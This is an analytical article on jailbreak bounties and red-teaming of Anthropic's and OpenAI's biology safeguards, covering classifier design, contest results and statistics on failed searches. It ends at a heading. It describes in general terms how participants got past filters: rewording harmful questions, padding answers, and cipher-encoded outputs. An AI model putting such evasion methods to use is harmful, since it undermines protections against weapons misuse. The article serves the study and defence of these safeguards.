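# Universal jailbreak bounties and the launches of biology-restricted AI models

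## What a jailbreak bounty is and when it can affect a launch

Companies that build large AI models train them to refuse dangerous requests, and often add separate filters. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past these safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across most harmful questions in a domain, such as biological weapons. Since 2024 two American developers, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), have run bounties for universal jailbreaks. A bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for finding and reporting a defined kind of flaw, a practice both companies adopted from software security.

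Some AI models may contain enough biological knowledge to help a novice work towards a weapon, so their developers restrict that knowledge and release the models only with extra safeguards. Anthropic relies mainly on Constitutional Classifiers, which are filter models that check prompts and answers and block those that help with weapons. A jailbreak bounty tests whether a skilled outsider can get past safeguards like these. Whether the result can delay a launch depends on when it arrives and what the company has committed to do about it.

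### From application to payout

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) shows how these bounties usually run. The programme covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI invited people it already trusted from biological red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. Others could apply with their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. Successful applicants signed a non-disclosure agreement and joined a dedicated platform.

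Participants then work against a fixed set of test questions. OpenAI set ten and asked for one prompt that would get them all answered in a new chat. For its next model, GPT-5, OpenAI added that the attempt must not set off moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, the 2024 announcement of its first bounty for universal jailbreaks, similarly counts a jailbreak as universal if it gets the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. The single-prompt requirement is stricter than what a real attacker faces, since an attacker can switch prompts whenever one stops working. OpenAI's 2025 rules allowed for this by offering a smaller prize to a team that got all ten questions answered with several prompts.

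Someone must also decide whether an answer is good enough to count. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a rubric of specific details that recur in the answers of a "helpful-only" model, which has no safeguards. An answer earns points for each of these details it contains. In a public challenge with eight questions, the pass mark for each question was between 3 and 6 points, always below the helpful-only model's average. One question required only 4 points, while the helpful-only model averaged 9.6. A participant can therefore pass every question with much worse answers than the model could give, and a "universal jailbreak" under the prize rules may not be enough to get a novice through a real project.

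Jailbreak bounties pay according to how well a jailbreak works. In May 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000, with more money for methods that worked on more questions and produced better answers. It estimated that the top prize would come to $520 an hour if a skilled red-teamer needed about 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person with a true universal jailbreak, $10,000 to the first team that succeeded with several prompts, and smaller sums for partial successes at its discretion. Paying only the first finder gives the second less reason to report a jailbreak, even though it may use a different method.

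OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. There is a good reason for this secrecy, since others could use a published jailbreak. But it also means outsiders usually learn what a bounty found only if the company chooses to tell them.

### Hired red-teamers and government testers

A bounty is one of several ways to attack a model with permission. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes how the company also used hired specialists and government testers for ChatGPT agent. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.) OpenAI gave a pre-release version of the product to 16 experienced red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety and asked them to score as highly as they could on a rubric based on its own account of the danger. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours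 over two weeks on the same task. The developer sets the schedule for this kind of testing, so it can have the findings before launch if it wants them.

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also had early access and attacked prototypes with questions that OpenAI supplied. UK AISI saw material that no ordinary attacker could see, including the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations and the text of the policy they apply. OpenAI acknowledged that this made flaws easier to find than they would be for a malicious user. Bounty participants normally work without such access, so their successes are closer to what a capable stranger could achieve, but their failures are weaker evidence that no flaw exists.

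A bounty draws more people into looking for jailbreaks and gives them a reason to report what they find. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), one purpose is to get reports of jailbreaks that their finders might otherwise have kept quiet or sold. The company also wanted a regular signal of how well its filters were working. A lack of reports is hard to interpret, because the safeguards may be strong or few people may be trying. Anthropic planned for this by tracking the number of active participants and by watching black markets for signs that a universal jailbreak sold for more than the bounty it offered.

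### Why a reusable method matters more than one leaked answer

The focus on universal jailbreaks comes from a threat model, an account of who might misuse a system and by what steps. Anthropic developed its model with advice from the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and a workshop of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic thinks making such weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently involves one or more steps where people get stuck. A novice would therefore need steady guidance, which Anthropic estimates at dozens of queries over weeks if not months.

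In that scenario, a single leaked answer gets the novice past one obstacle, and he returns with a new question after the next failure. The safeguards remain mostly effective if he needs a new jailbreak each time, but a method that works on nearly every question gives him an unrestricted adviser for as long as it works. Anthropic therefore worries most about what it calls "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which, to varying degrees, keep the model's answers detailed and correct and carry over from one question to the next. Its filters often stop people from extracting isolated facts that are already common knowledge, but Anthropic does not design them for that purpose.

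Remediation means changing the safeguards so that a reported jailbreak stops working. It can help even when a novice is already partway through a months-long project. Once the company blocks a reusable method, the novice keeps the answers already given but can't use that method to get more.

OpenAI reached a similar view after working with outside experts to map how an attacker might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus. It concluded that the attacker would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months, so it called preventing universal jailbreaks "the core area of focus for our work".

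The assumption about time is the weak point, because a novice might get a complete plan in one short session and then carry it out without the model. Anthropic says it has no confident view on how likely this is. It provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis, and acknowledges that its protection is lower when a little guidance is enough. OpenAI's threat model also covers experts who want help with known biological threats. An expert presumably needs fewer answers than a novice, so a bounty that pays in full only for universal methods is a poorer test of that danger.

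### What the companies' policies required in mid-2025

Both companies had written policies that tied release to safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version that took effect on 14 May 2025 and that the company has since rewritten, set a capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them. If a model crossed the threshold, or if Anthropic could not show that it fell short, the company had to apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than its models had needed until then. One part of ASL-3 protects the model's weights from theft. The other, the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, concerns misuse by customers and demands that the safeguards be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous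 capability. To meet it, Anthropic had to satisfy seven criteria:

1. Threat modelling: make a compelling case that it has mapped the ways in which an adversary could catastrophically misuse the system.
2. Defence in depth: build a series of layers, each meant to catch attempts that slip through the ones before.
3. Red-teaming: demonstrate that attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to extract, consistently, information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm compared with other available tools.
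4. Rapid remediation: show that it will find and fix jailbreaks promptly enough to keep the system from meaningfully increasing that ability.
5. Monitoring: specify in advance what evidence would show that the system is operating within the accepted risk, and review it at reasonable intervals.
6. Trusted users: set criteria for giving vetted users a version with reduced safeguards, under other controls that offer equivalent assurance.
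7. Third-party environments: document how models meet the other criteria when they run on a partner's platform.

Bounties appear in this list only under monitoring, where Anthropic gives tracking the responses to them as an example. The company already had to run a bounty for universal jailbreaks under the baseline standard, ASL-2, so having one did not go beyond that standard. When it first applied ASL-3, however, Anthropic counted its bounty towards four criteria: defence in depth, red-teaming, monitoring and third-party environments. A bad result would matter most for red-teaming, because a working universal jailbreak is close to a direct counterexample to what the company must demonstrate under that criterion. In May 2025 Anthropic argued that it met all seven criteria, reading the standard as requiring significant obstacles, not perfect protection.

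Staff compiled a Safeguards Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether it was sufficient. If they decided to proceed, they had to share that decision with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, before going ahead. Anthropic committed to restricting deployment if they could not conclude that the standard was met. A failed test could also change a release without stopping it, because the policy allowed interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking responses or substituting a less capable model in the dangerous domain.

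OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025 defines a level called High capability. In biology, a model reaches it when it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For each safeguard, staff must choose a measure of how well it works and a threshold for that measure. A table that OpenAI describes as illustrative lists results from public jailbreak bounties among the possible measures, along with expert red-teaming and the time taken to patch a known jailbreak.

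OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different terms of release. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation, but the board can reverse it. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, provided OpenAI announced the change and remained more protective than that developer. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the general direction of the suggested misuse safeguards fine but objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

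### Three relations and four tests

A bounty can relate to a launch in three ways. It can stop the launch if the company treats it as a launch condition, meaning that the company must have the result before release and would delay or change the release if the result were bad. It can change the safeguards but not the date if the company fixes what participants find and ships on schedule. If the model is already out, the bounty can inform only later versions. Four tests help distinguish these cases.

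A bounty can affect a launch decision only if its results arrive before the decision is made. In 2024 Anthropic offered participants a safeguard system that it had not yet deployed publicly. OpenAI opened applications for its ChatGPT agent bounty on 17 July 2025, when the model was already deployed, and testing began on 29 July, so the findings could not have delayed that launch.

The company also has to write down a pass mark in advance. This might be a rule that no release goes ahead while any known single method still answers all the test questions. Prize rules can't replace a pass mark because they determine when a participant gets paid, not what the company does next. Anthropic's policy expressly declined to fix hours, access or pass-fail criteria for red-teaming, on the reasoning that a principled threshold depends on how well the company monitors use and how fast it can respond to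 jailbreaks. That reasoning is fair, since a jailbreak that lasts a day is less dangerous than one that lasts a month. But without fixed criteria, executives can judge almost any result acceptable after the fact, and outsiders cannot tell whether a worse result would have changed anything.

For a bounty to affect a launch, someone must also have the authority to delay it. In mid-2025, both companies' written policies gave that authority to their own executives, and OpenAI's also gave it to the board. Neither policy gave bounty participants or government testers a veto.

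The remaining test is whether there is time before launch to fix what people find. Anthropic estimated that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that an attack exposing a fundamental weakness might require new defences that take weeks to months. If a bounty ends a week before release, the company has time for many classifier adjustments but not for new defences. If someone finds a fundamental weakness that late, the company has to postpone the launch, release the model with the dangerous domain blocked, or launch with the weakness unfixed.

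A bounty that meets all four tests is a launch condition. If results come early and leave time for repairs but there is no pass mark, the company will most likely improve the safeguards and keep the launch date. Executives may still choose to wait, but they are not required to. If results come after the decision, the other tests no longer matter for that model, though they may matter for its successor. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards across deployments, and Anthropic requires its Responsible Scaling Officer to consider the state of the bounty and any publicly available universal jailbreaks before the company deploys a novel model. A bounty on a released model can therefore serve as an early test for the next one, to the extent that the two share safeguards.

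## Anthropic's first bounties on prototype filters, August 2024 to February 2025

Anthropic ran its first two contests for universal jailbreaks on filters it had not yet built into any product. It announced the first on 8 August 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told Axios that AI developers' earlier bounties had not focused on jailbreaks and that many had excluded them. He said there was broad recognition that "all currently deployed models are jailbreakable to some extent". A bounty open to every jailbreak would therefore have paid mostly to confirm a known problem. Anthropic accepted only universal jailbreaks. HackerOne, which runs bounties for other firms,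 hosted the programme, and researchers had until 16 August to apply.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

The filters on trial were an early version of Constitutional Classifiers. Developers had mostly relied on training the model itself to refuse, and on retraining it with attacks that had worked. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the filters, found in early experiments that this retraining did not carry over reliably to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code. They moved the defence into two separate models. One reads what the user sends and the other reads what the guarded model answers. Anthropic builds them in six steps:

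1. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted topics. Obtaining restricted chemicals is forbidden, for example, while high-school chemistry is permitted.
2. A helpful-only model writes questions on all of these topics, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
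4. A helpful-only model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new attacks, which join the training data.
5. Staff add a pool of ordinary, harmless prompts and answers, so that the filters also learn what to let through.
6. Anthropic trains both filters on this material and sets the score above which each one blocks.

The filters' robustness improved by more than 40% when Sharma and colleagues added training examples generated from the list of permitted topics. A filter trained on many harmless chemistry questions can distinguish them more precisely from harmful ones. The constitution also lets staff adapt the filters quickly, because they can add a topic and generate new training data without collecting examples by hand.

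The input filter checks the whole prompt and either allows or blocks it. It also blocks attempts to agree on a code with the model, because the output filter checks only the answer and could miss a harmful one that makes no sense without the prompt.

The output filter has a harder job, since users expect to see an answer while the model is still writing it. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token the filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, and it stops the answer once that estimate passes the threshold. For a training answer of T tokens with the label y (1 if harmful, 0 if harmless), Anthropic minimises this quantity:

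loss = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1, …, T

p_k is the filter's estimate after the first k tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. Because the sum covers every point in the answer, the penalty is lower if the filter recognises a harmful answer early. L_NTP is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets its weight. This term keeps the filter from losing its general language ability as it learns the new task.

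In use, one high score is enough to end an answer, and Anthropic can't take back text the user has already read. Sharma and colleagues therefore wanted to train the filter on the highest score so far, not just the current one. This worked better but could make training unstable, so they started with the current score and gradually shifted to the highest. In a later version's test on 10,000 answers to attacks, the filter still let out harmful content before stopping the answer in 117 cases.

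### The invite-only bounty

About 800 people applied. Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, graded their applications for effort, skill and ethics, and the company invited 405 people, including six recruited by other routes. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. Most of the people invited reported some experience of jailbreaking.

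For two months, participants attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind the prototype filters. They tried to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it answered. An answer counted if it scored at least half as much as an average answer from a helpful-only model. Anthropic told participants how the system was built. For most of the programme, it also told them which answers had passed and let them resubmit once. A novice trying to build a weapon would get no such feedback, so in this respect the test was harder on the filters than real use would be.

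Participants sent in 113 reports, and Anthropic set aside 28 as inapplicable, off-topic or superseded. None of the remaining 85 got answers to all ten questions, even when Anthropic required only half as much detail as a helpful-only model gives, though nine got answers to more than six. When Anthropic required full detail, no report got more than five answers, and the best participant got six across all of their reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000, almost $3,000 of it for answering surveys about working hours.

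The result that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends partly on Anthropic's threshold for success. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on "the vast majority" of questions in a domain, but Anthropic required contestants to get all ten questions answered, so a method that got nine answered would have failed. For Anthropic's tests of later filters, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counted any attack that got more than five of eight questions answered at half detail as a "high-risk vulnerability". Some of the nine best reports from 2024 might well have qualified under a similar rule.

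However, the scores probably made those reports look more dangerous than they were. The most successful participants mainly either reworded a harmful question until it was nearly innocent or got the model to write so much that the answer gained points through length. Sharma and colleagues read many of the high-scoring answers and judged that they would have been of little practical use. Because the graders were easier to fool than the filters, the contest measured the prototype's strength less precisely than its headline result suggests.

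One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter flagged an answer. Anthropic did not count the report, reasoning that the classifiers themselves had worked. That is fair in a paper about classifiers, but an attacker could still have exploited the error, and a test of the classifiers alone would have missed it.

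The figure of "over 3,000 hours" is an estimate. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into short intervals, counted those in which each person was active, and chose an interval length that made the totals match the hours that 69 participants had reported. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The published figure is therefore close to the bottom of the range, although those participants may have overstated their hours.

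### The cost of the prototype and the redesign

Anthropic could not have sold the prototype. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and nearly all of that traffic has nothing to do with weapons. It was also expensive to run because both filters were built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded.

For the next version, Anthropic built the filters from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. It greatly expanded the list of permitted topics, used more training data that was also more varied, and reset the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues found that the new filters raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and increased computation by 23.7%. In an automated test with synthetic jailbreaks, the filters blocked more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for Claude without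 filters.

These figures are for filters that covered only chemical weapons. When Anthropic applied the new method to the wider set of topics from the bounty, the filters wrongly refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. Specialists would notice more wrongful refusals than that average suggests, since even the chemical-weapons version wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. Participants in the bounty had attacked the prototype, not its successor, which uses less compute. Readers of the paper's abstract could easily miss that the thousands of hours of human testing and the 0.38-point increase in refusals come from different systems.

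### The public challenge of February 2025

On 3 February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by filters for chemical weapons content. The challenge, launched in Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had eight successive levels, each with one question. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether they had passed each level.

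On the first day, a bug in the interface let some people advance through the levels without jailbreaking anything, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*. Anthropic offered no prize at first, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quoted a Twitter user who accused the company of "having the community do your work for you with no reward". On 5 February Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

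Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of the four methods to be universal. It called another borderline because the participant had to feed parts of the answer into the last question and rework the method for some of the other questions. The other two entrants got detailed answers to every question, but without a method that met the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid $55,000 in all, including $25,000 it added for the two entrants who had not won an advertised prize.

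Anthropic reported that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, in more than 300,000 chat interactions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes them only as participants. In a footnote to its own post, Anthropic explains that it counted only people who had passed at least one question, to see how the filters held up against those with some skill. Its safeguards report of May 2025 describes them as people who got past the filters on the first question. In all, 13,960 people tried the demonstration, in more than 800,000 chats and an estimated 10,000 hours or more. The four successes amount to about 1.2% of the 339 people, or about 0.03% of the 13,960.

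### What a failed search can show

Companies often report that testers spent a given number of hours and found nothing. The February 2025 challenge helps show how much evidence such a result provides, because its participants did find something.

There were four full passes in 3,700 hours, or one per 925 hours. Anthropic's safeguards report gives a mean of 50 hours and a minimum of 33, but these figures cover only the entrants who succeeded. Those entrants spent about 200 of the 3,700 hours, and people who never finished spent the other 3,500. The 50-hour mean is therefore a fair guide to how long a successful attacker works, but it understates how much testing a company should expect to need before somebody succeeds.

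Suppose for the moment that every hour of testing has the same small chance of producing a full pass, whoever does the work. With a rate of r finds per hour, the chance of finding nothing in n hours is e^(−rn). At one find per 925 hours, the chance that 1,000 hours of testing would turn up nothing is e^(−1000/925), or about 0.34. A company could run a 1,000-hour bounty on exactly this system, learn of no successful attack, and be wrong to feel reassured about a third of the time. The answer changes a good deal with what counts as a find and whose hours go into the total:

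| What counts as a find | Hours included | Hours per find | Chance of no find in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pass (4) | 3,700, by the 339 | 925 | 34% |
| Full pass (4) | about 10,000, by all users | about 2,500 | about 67% |
| Universal jailbreak (1) | 3,700, by the 339 | 3,700 | 76% |

The rate in the first row is also uncertain because it is based on only four passes. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly one pass in 360 hours to one in 3,400.

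When testers find nothing, statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the true rate of finds could be. They calculate the rate r at which an empty result would be just 5% likely. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/n, so after n hours without a find, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3 per n hours. For the 2024 bounty, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak gives a limit of about one per 1,000 hours. With the central estimate of 4,720 hours, the limit is about one per 1,570. Neither limit is very reassuring, since 25 people working full-time put in 1,000 hours in a week.

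If testers found universal jailbreaks at February's rate of one per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour search would still find none 44% of the time. The failure to find one in 2024 and the successful attack in 2025 are therefore compatible with equally strong filters. These results give little reason to believe that the prototype was more robust, even though it refused far more.

The February results suggest that some hours of testing are more useful than others, contrary to the assumption above. All four passes came in the last two days of the week. If people had worked evenly through the week and succeeded at a constant rate, the chance of that would have been (2/7)^4, or less than 1%. A more natural explanation is that people learn as they go. The 339 entrants averaged about 11 hours each, a third of the least time that any successful entrant needed. Twenty people who work for 50 hours each are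 therefore probably a much tougher test than a thousand people who try for an hour, though both count as 1,000 hours in the formula.

Attackers also differ in skill. In a later test of improved filters, no participant in Anthropic's bounty found a single jailbreak that got every question answered in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bound calculated from the bounty alone would have reflected only its participants' abilities, which fell short of these experts'.

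Many testers also try the same well-known tricks first. Repeated failures with the same trick add almost no new information, so 3,000 recorded hours of testing may include far fewer hours spent on new ideas.

Finally, the estimate applies only to a system that doesn't change. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout the February challenge, which makes that week's data unusually good, but in normal operation it would watch for people who repeatedly triggered the filters and fix the weaknesses it found. That could make a deployed system safer than these rates imply. However, Anthropic acknowledged in its safeguards report that the filters it later deployed might be less robust than those in the challenge, because they were smaller and had to refuse fewer harmless requests.

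### The dispute over partial jailbreaks

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) said he was disappointed that Anthropic had aimed for a single universal jailbreak. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps in the protection.

His complaint is right about the headline, since "no universal jailbreak" leaves out the nine reports that got more than six questions answered at half detail. It is less fair to the 2024 bounty itself, which paid for partial successes and whose results Sharma and colleagues published question by question. The February challenge fits his description better, because only people who passed all eight levels received anything.

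Anthropic made a universal jailbreak the goal because it pictures the attacker as a novice who needs help with one step after another. Sharma and colleagues add that the model's answers must be reliable, because a novice can't check them, and must give specific detail beyond general knowledge.

They illustrate the effect of incomplete answers with a simple model of a project in which every step must succeed. A step works 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on their best participant, they suppose that an attacker facing the filters gets full detail on 60% of the steps and half detail on the rest. The chance of success per step then falls from 95% to 77%. These losses multiply, and they calculate that over 50 steps the filters would cut the project's chance of success about 100,000-fold.

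Under the same assumptions, the chance of completing a short project of five steps drops from 77% to 27%, only about a threefold reduction. The model also assumes the attacker cannot retry, though Sharma and colleagues accept that real novices could recover from some mistakes by asking again. They present the model as an illustration, not an estimate. It mainly shows that the case for ignoring partial jailbreaks depends on the attacker needing help with a long series of steps, an assumption Anthropic itself has expressed some doubt about.

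The way the February entrants worked is better evidence for Anthropic's position. Even after getting seven questions answered, each of them needed at least three more hours for the eighth. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. A method that works on most questions evidently does not extend to the next one without more work, and a real attacker would have no grader to judge when an answer was good enough.

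But the 2024 results also partly support Willison. Attackers got the hardest of the ten questions answered in only four reports, and the easiest in more than 30. An attacker stuck on a step that resembles the easiest question needs only a partial jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing test questions that an attacker would need answered. That helps but doesn't remove the problem, because an expert who is missing one piece of knowledge needs different questions answered than a novice who is missing most of them. Requiring a universal jailbreak is a sensible test for the threat that worries Anthropic most, but a company that relies on it should also publish the partial results, as Anthropic did in 2024.

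### What the contests could influence

No launch depended on either contest, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already on the market without these filters and Anthropic added them only for testing. The company wrote that it wanted to gather data and make the method more robust before using it in its products. It hoped the filters would eventually let it release models that had crossed its capability threshold for weapons.

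The results therefore came early, with plenty of time for repairs, but Anthropic had published no rule for how it would respond to a bad result. If dozens of people had found universal jailbreaks in the first month, Anthropic would probably have done more work on the filters. That might have delayed a later model that needed them, but there was no release date to postpone in February 2025.

The contests were useful for improving the filters' design. The 2024 bounty exposed the error that let text through after a block. It also gave Anthropic a large collection of real attacks, which the company later used to test how fast it could repair its filters. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from the bounty by date and had a language model write variations on the earlier half as new training data. With that training, the success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new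 filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. The test conditions were favourable, because the later attacks came from the same group of people working on the same questions.

The February winners showed that disguised answers, such as ones written in cipher, could get past a filter that reads only the model's answers. Anthropic's next generation of filters reads each answer together with the prompt that produced it. The company also cited the February results in its case for releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model that needed such protection. Before that, it ran another bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an updated version of the filters, and raised the top reward to $25,000, as announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

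## The bounty before Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 as its first model under ASL-3. In the weeks before, it ran a bounty on the filters that would guard the new model. Its earlier contests had tested prototypes that were not tied to a product launch. This one closed four days before the release, so a bad result could, at least in principle, have delayed the launch.

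Anthropic (2025) opened applications on the day of its announcement and set Sunday 18 May as the closing date. Blockchain News' *Anthropic and HackerOne Launch Bug Bounty Program to Stress-Test Upgraded Anti-Jailbreaking System* (2025) dates the company's social media post about the programme to Wednesday 14 May. The site is aimed at cryptocurrency traders and is a weak source, but the date fits the post, in which Anthropic wrote that the bounty would run through Sunday. New applicants therefore had five days at most. Some researchers from the 2024 bounty had already started, though Anthropic did not publish when.

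The bounty was invite-only, which Anthropic said would let it respond to reports quickly. Participants attacked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already on sale, protected by an updated version of Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic had not yet deployed. Nobody in this bounty attacked Opus 4, so it was only an indirect test of the product Anthropic was about to release. An attacker needs a model that can understand a disguised question and answer it well, and a disguise too complicated for Claude 3.7 Sonnet might work on a stronger model.

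Anthropic advertised up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, but its safeguards report gives a range of $1,500 to $26,000. The company did not explain the difference.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| After the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic decides to apply stricter protections to its next, most advanced model, even if it does not yet know whether they are necessary |
| 3 April | Anthropic announces a developer conference for 22 May |
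| 14 May | A revised Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect, and Anthropic announces the bounty |
| 18 May | The bounty closes |
| 22 May | On the day of the conference, Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and moves participants to a new bounty on Opus 4 |

### What the participants found

Anthropic published much less about this bounty than about the two earlier contests. It wrote in the safeguards report that the bounty and other red-teaming had revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks". Most produced answers far worse and less complete than an unguarded model would give, though the company added that this varied. It did not say how many jailbreaks there were, when people found them or which ones came from the bounty. It also left out the number of participants and the hours they worked, so outsiders cannot compare the result with those of 2024 and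 February 2025.

*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (Perrigo, 2025), a TIME article from launch day, cites a spokesperson who said that the bounty programme had so far turned up one universal jailbreak. Anthropic had since patched it and paid the finder $25,000. That sum matches the top reward advertised in May, whereas the February challenge had offered $20,000 for a universal jailbreak, so the spokesperson was probably talking about the May bounty. If so, an outsider got past the filters meant for Opus 4 before the model went on sale, and Anthropic fixed the flaw without delaying the launch.

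Anthropic wrote that it had "identified" effective remediations for the full set of jailbreaks and had them available. It is unclear which were in use on 22 May, apart from the fix for the jailbreak that the spokesperson called patched.

### Automated tests of the release candidate

Anthropic also ran automated tests on a release candidate, the version it expected to ship unless a test found a problem. Some of these tests measured coverage, or how much dangerous biology the filters recognise. The filters blocked all the material from an internal trial about planning an attack. They also blocked 64.6% of the questions or answers in WMDP, a public question set used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and 72.3% of those in the Virology Capabilities Test.

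Anthropic had not expected to block everything in WMDP or the virology test, because both exclude the most dangerous material. From a virologist's point of view, 72.3% is rather high for a test that excludes clearly hazardous information. Anthropic offered filter exemptions to vetted customers who needed them for legitimate work.

Other tests measured how well the filters withstood jailbreaks. Staff combined 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreak techniques to make about 10,000 examples, leaving out disguises that even a helpful-only model could not follow. The filters blocked 99.7% of the examples, all but about 30. Staff also replayed attacks that, in an earlier bounty, had extracted at least half as much detail as a helpful-only model gives. The older filters blocked 93.1% of these attacks and the new ones blocked 98.3%, so about a quarter as many got through.

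The replay mattered to Anthropic's case because people had spent thousands of hours attacking the older filters, and the company could not assume that the smaller new ones were equally strong. The replay is some evidence that they were, but it doesn't test attacks that people might invent against the new filters. The score would also overstate the new filters' strength if Anthropic had trained them on similar attacks. In addition, the company used answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a weaker model than Opus 4, for its robustness tests.

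Only people attacking the new filters could make up for these gaps. Internal teams and outside partners tested release candidates, and the bounty added participants with a financial reason to try hard. This human testing was more relevant evidence than the 98.3%, but it is harder to judge without knowing how many hours the testers spent.

### A trial with a working jailbreak

Anthropic argued, among other things, that even a successful jailbreak might not help a novice much, because jailbreaks tend to make the model's answers worse. Anthropic tested this in an uplift trial, which measures how much a tool improves people's performance on a dangerous task. The 24 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours, over two to three days, to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus.

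Anthropic divided the participants into three groups of eight. One had only internet search, another had a helpful-only model, and the third had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied a recently discovered jailbreak for them. An expert red-teamer had developed the jailbreak, but Anthropic did not say whether it came from the bounty. Staff with extensive biosecurity experience then graded the plans against a rubric written in advance.

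The group with the helpful-only model did significantly better than both other groups. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only internet search, and the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak badly degraded the model's answers, and warned against assuming the same of other jailbreaks.

The trial was too small to show that the jailbreak gave no help. With eight people in each group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one and a half standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The jailbreak group also had trouble getting the tool to work at first and received an extra day to compensate. The trial better supports the finding that jailbroken answers helped these novices much less than unguarded ones did. That finding covers only novices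 using a ready-made tool. The person who developed the jailbreak could presumably have adapted it when an answer came out badly.

### Anthropic's case for release

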